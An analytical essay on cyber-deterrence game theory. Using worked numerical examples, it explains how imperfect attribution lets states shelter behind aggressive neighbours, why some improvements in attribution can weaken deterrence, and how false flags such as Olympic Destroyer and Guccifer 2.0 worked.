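Suppose states A and B each get 100 opportunities to attack a year and use 10 of them. The defender notices every attack and has no false alarms, but the evidence points to the true attacker only 70 per cent of the time and to the other suspect otherwise. Retaliation inflicts a loss of 100 units on an attacker, and the defender needs to be 60 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates.

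In a typical year the evidence points to B ten times, after seven of B's attacks and three of A's. The defender is therefore 70 per cent confident that B is guilty, and retaliates every time. An attack raises B's chance of punishment by 70 percentage points, so B attacks only when it would gain more than 70 units.

Now A becomes more aggressive and attacks 20 times a year. The evidence points to B 13 times, correctly after seven of B's attacks and wrongly after six of A's, so confidence in B's guilt drops to 7/13, or 54 per cent. B's behaviour has not changed and the forensic work is as good as before, but the defender is no longer sure enough to retaliate against B.

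B responds by attacking more, which makes it more suspect again. When B reaches about 12.9 attacks a year, the evidence points to it 15 times, after nine of its own attacks and six of A's, and confidence is back at 60 per cent. The defender then does equally well by retaliating or holding back, and in equilibrium it retaliates just often enough to keep B at that rate, which is 90 per cent of the time if B has about three opportunities a year worth between 63 and 70 units. In the full model, where B doesn't know the defender's exact threshold, the chance of retaliation falls gradually as confidence falls. The defender now suffers about 33 attacks a year, up from 20. A's new aggressiveness directly adds ten attacks, and B's shelter behind A adds nearly three.

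The more one attacker attacks, the more the others gain from attacking, which economists call strategic complementarity. Baliga and colleagues prove that when any attacker becomes more aggressive, no attacker's rate falls and the total number of attacks rises. A more aggressive defender has the opposite effect.

A sheltered suspect can still be worse off. Before the change, the defender strikes B ten times a year, three of them for A's attacks. Afterwards it strikes B 13 or 14 times a year, more than five of them for A's attacks. B still attacks more than before, because one more attack of its own now adds 63 units of punishment instead of 70.

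The size of the effect depends on the quality of the evidence and the number of suspects. The figures below show the defender's confidence in B's guilt when the evidence points to B, before B changes how often it attacks. In the row with three suspects, the third attacks as often as B, and mistaken evidence is equally likely to point to either of the two innocent suspects.

| How often the evidence points to the true attacker | All attack equally often | A attacks twice as often | A attacks five times as often |
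|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, two suspects | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 70%, three suspects | 70% | 61% | 44% |
| 70%, two suspects | 70% | 54% | 32% |
| 50%, two suspects | 50% | 33% | 17% |

A state gets little shelter from an aggressive neighbour when the evidence is very good. A third suspect also weakens the effect, because some of A's misattributed attacks then count against that suspect instead of B. A defender with a 60 per cent threshold would then keep retaliating against B even after A doubled its rate of attack. When the evidence is no better than chance, the defender's confidence that B is responsible equals B's share of all attacks. The generic intrusions by AI agents in Balassone and colleagues' experiment are closer to this last case, so the spread of such agents should make shelter more valuable.

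### Why the feedback settles down

Feedback like this often leads to more than one stable outcome. In economists' models of crime waves, the same city can settle into either low or high crime. The police can investigate every crime while crime is rare, which keeps it rare. Once crime is common, they are overstretched, so crime is worth the risk and stays common. One might expect cyber conflict to shift in the same way, from mutual restraint to widespread attacks in which each attacker hides among the other suspects.

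Baliga and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in their game, which always has exactly one equilibrium. Suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to one another. If A and B both double their attacks from 10 to 20 a year, the evidence points to B after 14 of B's attacks and 6 of A's, so confidence in B's guilt stays at 70 per cent. With false alarms, confidence rises. Suppose that two accidents a year also look like attacks by B. When each state attacks 10 times, B is guilty in 7 of the 12 cases where the evidence points to it, or 58 per cent. When each attacks 20 times, B is guilty in 14 of 22, or 64 per cent. A general rise in attacks would therefore push this defender over its threshold of 60 per cent, and it would retaliate again.

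The proof that there is only one equilibrium uses the same idea. Because each attacker wants to attack more when the others do, there must be a most violent equilibrium, in which every attacker attacks at least as often as in any other. Suppose there were also a calmer one. Take the attacker whose attack rate rises by the largest factor from the calmer equilibrium to the violent one, for example one that attacks three times as often while the others at most double their rates. Whatever the signal, this attacker is at least as suspect in the violent equilibrium, so it faces at least as much retaliation there. But then it has no reason to attack more often, so the calmer equilibrium cannot exist.

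When there is only one equilibrium, one can examine the effect of a policy change without first guessing which of several outcomes the world is in, though that equilibrium may not be peaceful.

In the example, equilibrium also narrows the difference between the attackers. If both states attacked for any gain above 70 units, A would attack 20 times and B 10. In equilibrium, B attacks for any gain above 63 and does so nearly 13 times. The more aggressive state still attacks more often, but it draws more suspicion, so it needs a larger gain to attack than the other state does. Baliga and colleagues prove this for cases where the evidence is equally good against every suspect. An aggressive state that is unusually good at hiding might not need a larger gain.

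### Concentrating on the worst offenders

A government may weaken deterrence by reserving its threats for the adversaries that attack most. The US Department of Defense's 2018 cyber strategy announced a focus on states that could pose strategic threats, "particularly China and Russia". Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, argued that this focus would embolden other states, whose attacks would then give China and Russia new opportunities too.

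Suppose that the defender in the example announces that it will punish only A. B can then attack for any gain, however small. If B attacks 40 times a year, the evidence points to A after 14 of A's 20 attacks and 12 of B's 40, so the defender's confidence in A's guilt is 14/26, or 54 per cent. By freeing B to attack, the policy has weakened the evidence against A, and the defender must either strike A on evidence that falls short of its own standard or let A go unpunished too.

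Alexander Wolitzky, one of the model's creators, described a cruder version of the mistake in the MIT News article *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*. If the United States instinctively blames Russia and China after every cyberattack, he said, "this gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks." He compared this to punishing only one of several firms that pollute a river, which encourages the others to keep polluting.

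Baliga and colleagues argue that a government that can commit itself in advance should direct extra retaliation at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, meaning states whose attacks are easy to attribute and who respond to a small increase in the risk of punishment, perhaps because their own networks are vulnerable. How much a state attacks overall matters little. If nearly all of A's opportunities to attack are worth several times the penalty, slightly more retaliation will not stop A from taking them. But if many of B's opportunities are worth only a little more than its cutoff for attacking, the same effort will prevent a good number of B's attacks, and A will have fewer of them to hide among.

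This is a good argument against ignoring minor adversaries, but a weaker one against giving priority to major ones. The game treats every attack as equally harmful, whereas a government might reasonably accept several more thefts of personnel files by B in return for one fewer attack on its power grid by A. The game also leaves out budget limits, but real agencies have a limited number of analysts and must choose which adversaries to study. Focusing "particularly" on major adversaries also does not rule out retaliating against B, and B gains impunity only if it believes that the defender will not retaliate against it.

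### Relaxing the assumptions

In the model, the defender always at least breaks even by striking a proven culprit, but real governments may be too afraid of a nuclear power to retaliate even when they are certain of its guilt. If that were true of every suspect, no state would be punished and none would need shelter. More plausibly, it is true of some. Suppose the defender would never strike A, the stronger state, but would strike B. A's attacks still shelter B by weakening the case against it, but B's attacks no longer affect how often A attacks. There is still only one equilibrium, because the proof requires only that greater suspicion of a state never leads to less retaliation against it.

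The model also assumes that everyone understands the situation. B can take advantage of A's new aggressiveness only if B knows about it and expects the defender to know too, so secret aggression gives other attackers no cover. Iran's other enemies, for example, gained none from Stuxnet while the Iranians blamed faulty parts for the damage. Once aggression is known, it may keep sheltering others long after it ends, since a state can keep its bad reputation for years. The model leaves out this delay because the defender's beliefs about attack rates are correct in equilibrium.

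Attackers must also have some idea of how good the defender's evidence is. If B overestimates the investigators, it will hold back even when A has made the evidence against B too weak to act on. Baliga and colleagues say that the effects they find when the evidence changes would also arise if attackers could judge its quality only roughly, but they do not model that case.

Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) doubt that attackers know what the defender can do in return, because cyber weapons rely largely on undisclosed vulnerabilities and demonstrating a weapon would make it useless. A risk-neutral attacker that is unsure about the penalty can use the average penalty it expects, so the results on shelter still hold. The analysis becomes more complicated if the defender can influence what attackers believe about its strength. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*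 (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies that case, but with a single attacker, so shelter cannot arise.

The assumption of one attack at a time is less restrictive than it looks, because if opportunities come to each attacker independently and at random moments, two will practically never coincide. Even simultaneous attacks leave the results intact as long as the total loss is the sum of the losses from each attack and the evidence about one is unaffected by the others. The second condition is more likely to fail, since a wave of attacks by A may leave investigators too busy to look properly into an attack by B. The number of attacks then matters as well as each suspect's share, as in the models of crime waves. B would get even more shelter, but there might no longer be a single equilibrium, and a region could tip into widespread attacks. Frequent attacks by one state can also help the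 defender, because they give investigators more of that state's code and habits to study. This makes its later attacks easier to recognise and leaves less room for others to hide behind it.

Attackers in the published model do not care what happens to one another. A 2018 draft by Baliga and colleagues adds a provocateur, an attacker that benefits when the defender punishes its rival. With two attackers, all the earlier results hold, and a stronger wish to provoke makes both attack more. With three or more, greater aggression by one attacker does not always make the others more aggressive. For example, the provocateur may attack in the hope that the defender will blame state B. If state C becomes more aggressive, the defender will blame C more often and B less often, so provocation becomes less rewarding and the provocateur may attack less.

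Complementarity also weakens when the defender can commit to its responses in advance, because it can then choose to deter B even when suspicion has shifted to A.

### Incidents and what a test would need

To support the mechanism, Baliga and colleagues cite the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, which Russian hackers disguised as North Korean, and a National Security Agency report that Russian hackers used Iranian tools to get into organisations in the Middle East. They believe North Korea's and Iran's records of hacking made attacking less risky for Russia and so helped make it more aggressive.

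The incidents show that attackers look for cover behind states with bad reputations, but not that Russia would have attacked less without that cover. Russia had its own motive in the Olympic case, since the International Olympic Committee had suspended the Russian Olympic Committee over doping. The model's central prediction is that when one state becomes more aggressive for its own reasons, others will attack the same victim more often, especially in ways that are hard to trace.

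Testing this with records of past attacks is difficult, because those records depend on attribution. In the example, suppose that a database lists each attack under whichever state the evidence points to. If A doubles its rate and B changes nothing, the number of attacks listed under B still rises from 10 to 13, because three more of A's attacks are attributed to B. If B responds as the model predicts, the number rises to 15. A researcher who found that B's recorded attacks had risen after A's would not know how much of the increase B had caused by attacking more. Events that give several states a reason to attack at once, such as a war or the leak of a powerful hacking tool, would produce a similar pattern.

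A laboratory experiment could avoid these problems, since the experimenter knows who attacked. The experimenter could raise one player's reward for attacking and see whether the others attack more. The experiment would also show whether people in the defender's role reason as the model assumes. Psychologists have often found that people give too little weight to base rates, meaning how common each explanation was before the new evidence. A defender with that habit would keep punishing B whenever the evidence pointed to B, however often A attacked, so B would get less shelter than the model predicts. A defender that blamed A, the usual suspect, whatever the evidence would give B more shelter than the model predicts.

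## When better attribution weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that, in their model, some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence, while others can lead every suspect to attack more. The US government has long seen better evidence as the remedy when weak evidence lets attackers hide behind one another. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then Secretary of Defense, warned potential aggressors that "the United States has the capacity to locate them", and in its 2015 cyber strategy the Pentagon called attribution a fundamental part of deterrence. According to Defense One (2026), the government promises in its 2026 cyber strategy to "impose consequences" on adversaries, which also requires knowing who they are.

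One test of an improvement in attribution is to hold every suspect's attack rate fixed and ask how much attacking would now raise each suspect's own chance of being punished. If the improvement makes this increase larger for some suspects and smaller for none, nobody attacks more in equilibrium. Suspects who face more retaliation attack less, which makes it harder for the others to attack without being suspected.

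### Improvements that always help

The simplest way to improve attribution without weakening deterrence is to detect more attacks whose source is clear once they are detected. Suppose Stuxnet had contained a technical feature unique to American attacks. By learning to detect such programs, Iran would have become more likely to retaliate against the United States and no more likely to hit anyone else by mistake. The United States would have had less reason to attack, and Iran's other adversaries would have been less able to count on Iran blaming the United States for their attacks.

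More surprisingly, deterrence also improves when the victim stops detecting attacks that it would blame on the wrong party. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with the intrusions of 1998, which American investigators first attributed to Iraq and then traced to three teenagers. Suppose the evidence points to Iraq in ten intrusions, but Iraq is responsible for only six and independent hackers for the other four. An American government that needs to be 75 per cent sure will not retaliate. If it never detected the hackers' intrusions, the evidence against Iraq would be correct in every remaining case, and the government could retaliate. The hackers would be no bolder, since nobody was punishing them anyway.

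Reducing false alarms helps deterrence for two reasons. A suspect that has not attacked is less likely to be punished, so attacking raises its risk of punishment by more. Evidence of an attack is also more likely to be genuine, so the victim becomes more willing to act on it.

Finally, the victim gains by detecting more attacks if identification stays as good as before. Suppose it used to notice 40 per cent of attacks, whoever launched them, and now notices 80 per cent, with the evidence pointing to the right culprit just as often in the new cases. Each attack is then twice as likely to set off an alarm, and each alarm is at least as convincing as before. The victim's confidence here depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate, so doubling detection raises confidence as much as halving false alarms.

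### Seeing more attacks and punishing none

Better detection can backfire when it makes the attacker harder to identify. In Baliga and colleagues' first counterexample, which uses invented figures, Iran is the defender and its possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran has no false alarms and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It then gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks.

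| | Iran misses it | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attack, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attack, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose each rival gets 30 opportunities to attack. For Israel, four-fifths of these are worth as much as the penalty for being caught, and the rest are worth half as much. For Saudi Arabia, half are worth as much as the penalty, and the rest are worth a quarter as much.

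Before attribution improves, Israel attacks 24 times and Saudi Arabia 15, so their attack probabilities are 4/5 and 1/2. Sixteen of the Israeli attacks and five of the Saudi ones look Israeli, so when Iran sees such an attack, it is 16/21, or 76 per cent, sure that Israel is guilty, and it retaliates. Iran also retaliates after attacks that look Saudi, because only Saudi attacks do. An attack raises Israel's chance of punishment by two-thirds and Saudi Arabia's by one-third. Israel and Saudi Arabia therefore use only their more valuable opportunities to attack.

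After the improvement, Iran detects the eight Israeli attacks it used to miss but mistakes them for Saudi ones. Only five of the 13 attacks that look Saudi really are, so Iran is just 38 per cent sure of Saudi guilt when it sees one. It stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at all 30 of its opportunities. Ten Saudi attacks now look Israeli instead of five, which lowers Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt to 16/26, or 62 per cent, when an attack looks Israeli. Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well, and Israel also starts to attack at all 30 of its opportunities. Iran is then 67 per cent sure when an attack looks Israeli and 50 per cent sure when one looks Saudi, and it never retaliates against either country.

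Iran now notices 50 attacks out of 60, up from 26 out of 39. Deterrence collapses so completely partly because Iran was barely sure enough to retaliate in the first place. If it needed to be only 60 per cent sure who had attacked, it would keep retaliating after attacks that looked Israeli, and Israel would still attack 24 times. But Saudi Arabia would still escape punishment and double its attacks.

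One might object that Iran's information has not really improved. Iran used to know that any attack that looked Saudi was Saudi. Now it cannot be sure, and ignoring the new detections would not help, because it cannot tell them from real Saudi attacks.

### A clue whose absence suggests innocence

The second counterexample avoids this objection. The new information is strictly better, since the defender could ignore it and still have the old evidence. There is also only one suspect, so the suspect cannot count on someone else being blamed. The same problem could therefore arise for any inspector watching a single party, including a treaty inspector.

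The United States watches for attacks by North Korea. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers appears after three-quarters of attacks and in a quarter of periods without one. North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it loses if the United States retaliates, and the United States retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that North Korea attacked.

In equilibrium, North Korea attacks in 12 of every 48 periods. The traffic appears after nine of those attacks and in nine of the 36 quiet periods, so it indicates a 50 per cent chance of an attack. At those odds the United States does equally well by retaliating or holding back, and when it sees the traffic, it retaliates two-thirds of the time. An attack makes the traffic 50 percentage points more likely, so it raises the chance of retaliation by about 33 points. The expected harm to North Korea from that increase equals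 its gain from attacking.

American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in a quarter of attacks. In another half, they see only the suspicious traffic, and the remaining quarter still go unnoticed. Whenever the analysts find the snippet, the United States is certain that North Korea attacked, so it retaliates.

But traffic without the snippet is now weaker evidence of a North Korean attack. If North Korea still attacked 12 times, such traffic would follow six attacks and appear in nine quiet periods, so the United States would be only 40 per cent sure and would not retaliate. Baliga made the same argument about Russia to Kellogg Insight, saying that if Russia had really attacked, the better intelligence would have detected it. The United States would then punish North Korea only for the quarter of attacks in which analysts find the snippet. That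 one-in-four chance of punishment is too low to outweigh North Korea's gain of a third, so it attacks more.

The new equilibrium has 16 attacks in 48 periods, a probability of 1/3. Eight of the attacks produce traffic without the snippet, and so do eight of the 32 quiet periods, which brings American confidence back to 50 per cent. The United States now retaliates in a third of these cases and always retaliates when the analysts find the snippet, which together again balance North Korea's gain.

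The discovery lets the United States be sure of the attacker in four of its reprisals, and it strikes North Korea by mistake fewer than three times instead of six. But it also suffers four more attacks. The benefits and harms of its uncertain reprisals cancel out on average, so its net gain from reprisals comes from the four certain ones. The model assumes that an attack harms the United States more than a correct reprisal benefits it, so the United States is worse off overall.

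Changing how often the analysts find the snippet shows where the damage stops. The figures below keep everything else in the example the same.

| Share of attacks in which analysts find the snippet | Probability that North Korea attacks | Chance of retaliation after traffic without the snippet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 67% |
| 10% | 28% | 58% |
| 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 36% | 17% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

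Once analysts find the snippet in more than a third of attacks, the certainty of retaliation in those cases deters North Korea, and attacks stop. If North Korea's gains varied from one opportunity to the next, attacks would fall gradually instead. The discovery is therefore very beneficial if analysts find the snippet often, but it does harm if they seldom find it.

### Seeking too much certainty

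In the slide set *Deterrence in Cyberspace*, Bueno de Mesquita calls the mistake in the North Korean case "chasing too much certainty". More generally, a government becomes more willing to retaliate as it grows more confident about who attacked. If it already retaliates nearly every time at 80 per cent confidence, it can hardly retaliate more at 100 per cent, but it may retaliate much less at 60.

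Suppose the evidence points to state B after each of 100 attacks, but B carried out 80 of them and state A carried out the other 20. The government retaliates 90 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent sure, so it punishes B for 72 of its attacks. A new test then proves B's guilt in 50 of the 80. The remaining cases are 30 attacks by B and 20 by A, so the government is only 60 per cent sure that B is responsible for each of these, and at that level it retaliates 60 per cent of the time. It now punishes B for all 50 proven attacks and 18 of the other 30, or 68 in total, which is four fewer than before the test.

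By contrast, a cautious government that never retaliates below 90 per cent confidence would punish none of B's 80 attacks before the test and 50 after it. Certainty is therefore valuable when the government would otherwise hold back, but can do harm when it would have retaliated anyway.

Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty is usually a mistake, but "usually" seems too strong for cyberattacks because victims so often hold back. After Titan Rain, for example, the United States suspected China but did not retaliate. Such a government is closer to the cautious one in the example, and proof would make it more willing to act. Baliga and colleagues made a more guarded claim in their 2018 draft, that the net effect depends on whether the extra retaliation after clear evidence outweighs the lost retaliation after ambiguous evidence.

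The harm also depends on attackers knowing about the improvement, since otherwise better information can only help the defender. Baliga and colleagues think it unrealistic that attackers would know nothing about it, and military planners seem to agree. In a scenario described by Vonk and colleagues, the attacking state carefully examines the defender's ability to detect and attribute the attack before it decides. A secret improvement may not stay secret for long. If the United States kept quiet about the snippet and North Korea went on attacking 12 times in 48 periods, American reprisals would fall from 12 to 3, and North Korea would eventually notice.

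The other condition is that the defender cannot commit in advance. If the United States could commit to keep retaliating after two-thirds of all alarms, with or without the snippet, North Korea would have no more reason to attack than before. Commitment would have a greater drawback for Iran. It could hold both rivals to their old attack rates by sticking to its old rule, but 8 of every 13 reprisals against Saudi Arabia would be for Israeli attacks.

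Edwards and colleagues, who model a game between one attacker and one victim, also write that a victim rarely gains by improving its own attribution. They reason that blame does not hurt some attackers, so identifying them does not deter them, and that the public is angrier with a government that knows the culprit and does nothing. Yet in the same game, an attacker that would lose more from blame than it would gain from attacking will hold back if it thinks the victim is likely enough to identify it. Better attribution can therefore deter that attacker, if it knows about the improvement. They also expect more stability if both sides improve their attribution, since a state that cannot tell who is attacking it may decide that it has little to lose by striking first.

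### When attribution gets worse

The same reasoning applies in reverse to the question of which losses of attribution do the most harm. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky touch on this in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, in The National Interest, writing that getting worse at attribution can sometimes improve deterrence. The rest of this comparison is inferred from their model, and nobody has tested it against real attacks.

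Suppose that A and B each attack ten times a year, the evidence points to the true attacker eight times out of ten and to the other state the other two times, and the victim retaliates if it is at least 60 per cent sure who attacked. The table shows what happens after various losses, before either state changes its behaviour.

| What changes | Confidence in A when evidence points to A | Confidence in B when evidence points to B | Share of A's attacks for which A is punished | Share of B's attacks for which B is punished |
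|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The victim misses the two attacks by A that used to look like B's | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| The victim misses four attacks by A that used to point to A | 67% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Four attacks by A that used to point to A now point to B | 67% | 57% | 40% | 0% |
| Four accidents a year look like attacks by B | 80% | 57% | 80% | 0% |

If the victim misses attacks that it used to blame on the wrong state, deterrence does not suffer, and the mistaken reprisals against B end. If it misses attacks that it used to attribute correctly, A becomes bolder, but this does not weaken the evidence against B. Misidentification does more harm, because the same four attacks also weaken the evidence against B. False alarms can weaken it too, even if no attacker has become better at hiding.

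AI could cause several of these losses. If many attackers come to use similar AI tools, a possibility Lohn raises, the victim may recognise that the evidence is generic and not retaliate. This has the same effect on deterrence as missing the attacks. Successfully imitating another attacker is worse, because it also weakens the evidence against the imitated state. False alarms could also become more common if cheap AI agents lead to more simulated attacks, since a victim may mistake a test for a real attack, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018.

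AI may also help victims notice more intrusions. This creates the danger shown in the Iranian example only if the newly noticed attacks look like attacks that the victim already punishes. If they are recognisably different, the evidence about other attacks is as good as before. It would also be a mistake to stop looking for attacks that are hard to attribute, because a real victim that notices an intruder can remove it and repair the weakness. The model leaves this out, since it treats the damage as done once an attack has taken place.

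Losing a decisive clue may do little harm, or even help. If North Korea's hackers stopped using the snippet, its absence would no longer suggest that North Korea was innocent, and the probability of an attack in the example would fall back from 1/3 to 1/4. But if other hackers copied the snippet, the United States would retaliate against North Korea for the other hackers' attacks until it learned of the forgery. After that, it could no longer rely on even a genuine snippet.

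## False flags: who is imitated and when it pays

A hacker who copied North Korea's snippet to mislead investigators would be carrying out a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's work. The term comes from ships that flew another country's flag to confuse an enemy. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The Cipher Brief, a national security website, that he would use it only for imitations of someone real. Inventing a fictitious hacker only hides the attacker, but imitating a real state may also lead the victim to retaliate against that state.

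### Three aims

An attacker may want to escape punishment, get a rival punished, or create so much doubt that nobody is punished. Suppose the victim retaliates only when it is at least 60 per cent sure who attacked, and that without any deception the evidence would make it 80 per cent sure of the real culprit. To escape, the culprit has to reduce that figure to below 60 per cent. To get a rival punished, it has to raise the victim's confidence in the rival's guilt to at least 60 per cent, which usually takes a much better forgery. To ensure that nobody is punished, it only has to keep the victim's confidence in each suspect's guilt below 60 per cent, and contradictory clues can do that.

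Robert Dannenberg, a former CIA official, told The Cipher Brief that false flags in cyberspace seldom fool intelligence services for long and are mostly "about muddying the water at least in the mind of the public." This can still help the attacker, because a government that knows the culprit may hold back if its voters and allies are unconvinced.

Soviet intelligence tried to get a rival blamed before the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles by distributing leaflets, supposedly from the Ku Klux Klan, that threatened African athletes. The historian Thomas Rid recalls the episode in the South China Morning Post's *Russia 'hacked the Olympics'*. The US government quickly exposed the forgery, and no African athletes withdrew.

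### Whom a forger imitates

Baliga and colleagues extend their model by letting one attacker imitate the others. They find that, other things being equal, it more often imitates a state that is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to mimic. The attacker wants the defender to suspect it as little as possible. The defender suspects it less when its own attacks are a smaller share of similar-looking incidents, so it imitates a state with many genuine ones.

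Suppose a forger, M, attacks ten times a year and can make its attacks look like A's or B's. A attacks 30 times a year and B ten. The defender notices every attack and has no false alarms. When A or B attacks, the evidence points to the right state 80 per cent of the time and to each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. Without M's forgeries, the evidence would point to A 25 times a year and to B 11 times.

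If M always imitated A, the evidence would point to A 35 times, and M would be behind ten of those cases, or 29 per cent. M would be behind none of the cases that pointed to B, so imitating B would be safer. M has a reason to switch unless it is equally suspect either way, which happens when it imitates A about seven times and B three times. It is then behind 22 per cent of the cases that point to A and 22 per cent of those that point to B. M wants this share as low as possible because it doesn't know exactly how sure the defender needs to be.

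The table shows how M's choice changes with A's behaviour and the defender's evidence.

| What A does and what the defender sees | Genuine attacks that seem to be A's | Genuine attacks that seem to be B's | Share of M's forgeries that imitate A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks 30 times, as above | 25 | 11 | 69% |
| The defender misses half of A's attacks | 13 | 9.5 | 58% |
| The evidence points to A after only half of A's attacks | 16 | 15.5 | 51% |
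| A attacks only ten times | 9 | 9 | 50% |

M prefers to imitate a state whose attacks are easy to detect, because an attack that the defender never notices gives M no cover. More surprisingly, M also prefers a state whose attacks are easy to identify, because if A's attacks reliably look like A's, M has more genuine cases to hide among. Finally, M prefers a state it can copy well, since a failed forgery may point back to M. Baliga and colleagues suggest that states with less sophisticated cyber weapons may be easier to copy.

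The model has only one forger because having several would make it harder to predict which state is imitated. Each forger that imitates state A makes other forgers imitating A harder to identify, so forgers gain by imitating the same state, and any of several states could become the usual choice.

Their forger also doesn't care what happens to the state it imitates. A forger that wanted a reprisal would have a further reason to imitate A. In the example, evidence that points to A is right in 24 of 32 cases, or 75 per cent, while evidence that points to B is right in 8 of 14, or 57 per cent. A defender with a threshold of 60 per cent would strike A but not B. Without M's three forgeries a year, evidence against B would be right 73 per cent of the time and the defender would strike B too, so M's imitation protects B from punishment for the attacks B does carry out.

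### Four disguises

On 9 February 2018, a program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The attackers used North Korean internet addresses and copied features of programs written by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, found that Olympic Destroyer and a Lazarus program both wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. Other analysts found that Olympic Destroyer shared code with programs used by two Chinese groups. Talos noted that the Lazarus features were already public, so anyone could have copied them, and concluded that the software alone wasn't enough to identify its author.

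The best forgery was in the "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools used to build a program. Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component had a header identical to that of a Lazarus program. Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky wrote on its research blog, Securelist, that they found the match on 13 February and thought it too good to be true. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, but the file referred to a component that did not exist when that tool came out, and its start-up code came from the 2010 version. The forgers had copied the header from Lazarus. In another version, apparently built in a hurry just after the attack, they forgot to fake it.

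Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) raised the possibility of a false flag five days after the attack. Anonymous US officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, before the Games ended, and Kaspersky published its proof of the forgery in March. Governments did not make open accusations until October 2020. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* blamed the GRU, and an indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* named two officers who allegedly wrote parts of the program.

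The mixture of North Korean and Chinese clues was better suited to creating doubt than to getting North Korea punished. SecurityWeek mentions retaliation as another possible Russian motive, because Lazarus had earlier tried to blame Russians for one of its own campaigns.

The hackers who took the French television channel TV5Monde off the air in April 2015 put much less effort into their disguise. Calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate, they falsely claimed the attack for Islamic State, but did little else to hide who they were. According to The Cipher Brief, investigators and French intelligence soon suspected APT28, a group linked to the GRU. France officially blamed the GRU ten years later, in the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). According to Global Voices' *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services,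 private companies, and media* (2025), this was the first time France had accused Russia on the basis of its own intelligence.

Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker, appeared in June 2016 and claimed to have broken into the Democratic National Committee. According to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*, GRU officers invented Guccifer after others had publicly accused Russia, to undermine the accusation. The indictment alleges that on 15 June they used a server in Moscow for 37 minutes to search for English phrases that then appeared in Guccifer's first post. Baliga and colleagues count the case as a misidentification in which investigators first blamed the Romanian, but the order of events in the indictment suggests otherwise. The US government formally blamed Russia that October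 and charged the officers in July 2018.

The Russian use of Iranian tools may not have been meant as a disguise. Turla, a group that the French Foreign Ministry links to the FSB (*Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France*), broke into the servers of Iranian hackers and took their code, passwords and lists of victims. It also entered some victims' networks through backdoors the Iranians had installed. The American NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported the operation and judged that the Iranians almost certainly did not know about it (NSA and NCSC, 2019). Baliga and colleagues treat the operation as an effort to hide behind Iran, but the two agencies describe a search for more victims and more intelligence.

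In that case, investigators identified the Russians before they recognised the Iranian tools. In late 2017 and early 2018, the NCSC described Turla's use of two of the tools, but analysts worked out only later that these were very likely Iranian. The method could still be a powerful disguise, because some of the traces were real. In some networks, someone using an address associated with Iranian hackers had installed the program that Turla later used. Such evidence would pass forensic tests for forgery, like the one that exposed the Olympic header.

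Officials or analysts suspected Russia early in the Olympic and TV5Monde cases, but governments took 32 months and ten years, respectively, to accuse it officially. The forgeries may not have caused those delays, since governments also hold back for diplomatic reasons or to protect sources. Alexander Klimburg, a cyber policy researcher, told Coda Story that the Turla disclosure had been costly. He thought its main purpose was probably to discourage further false flags, which are dangerous if states retaliate against the wrong adversary.

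### Why the record contains only failures

We know about all four cases because someone recognized the deception or identified the real intruder. An undetected false flag would be recorded as an attack by the state it imitated. Four known cases suggest about eight attempts if investigators expose half of all false flags, and about 40 if they expose one in ten. The cases don't show which estimate is closer.

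The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Investigators look hardest at spectacular attacks, and they catch careless forgers more easily than careful ones. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Cipher Brief that there are surprisingly few known false flags and that many of them lead back to Russia. Russia may use false flags most, or Western agencies may watch Russia most closely.

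Other countries have tried false flags. Iranian hackers who attacked American banks from September 2012 used the name of a group affiliated with Hamas and put Arabic rather than Farsi comments in their code. North Korean hackers planted Russian comments in theirs, but native speakers soon noticed the mistakes.

Forgers have imitated North Korea, China and Iran, which fits the prediction that they imitate aggressive states. But researchers publish a great deal about those states' hackers, which also makes them easier to copy, so these cases cannot separate the two explanations. It would help to know whether forgers also imitate a state that attacks often but whose methods few people know, though such a forgery might be unusually hard to recognise.

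Some misleading similarities between attacks are unintentional. The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, largely attributed to Iran, and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, blamed on North Korea, both used a disk-wiping tool called RawDisk. An analyst who treated every shared tool as a sign of a false flag would end up clearing guilty states.

### Starting a war between two others

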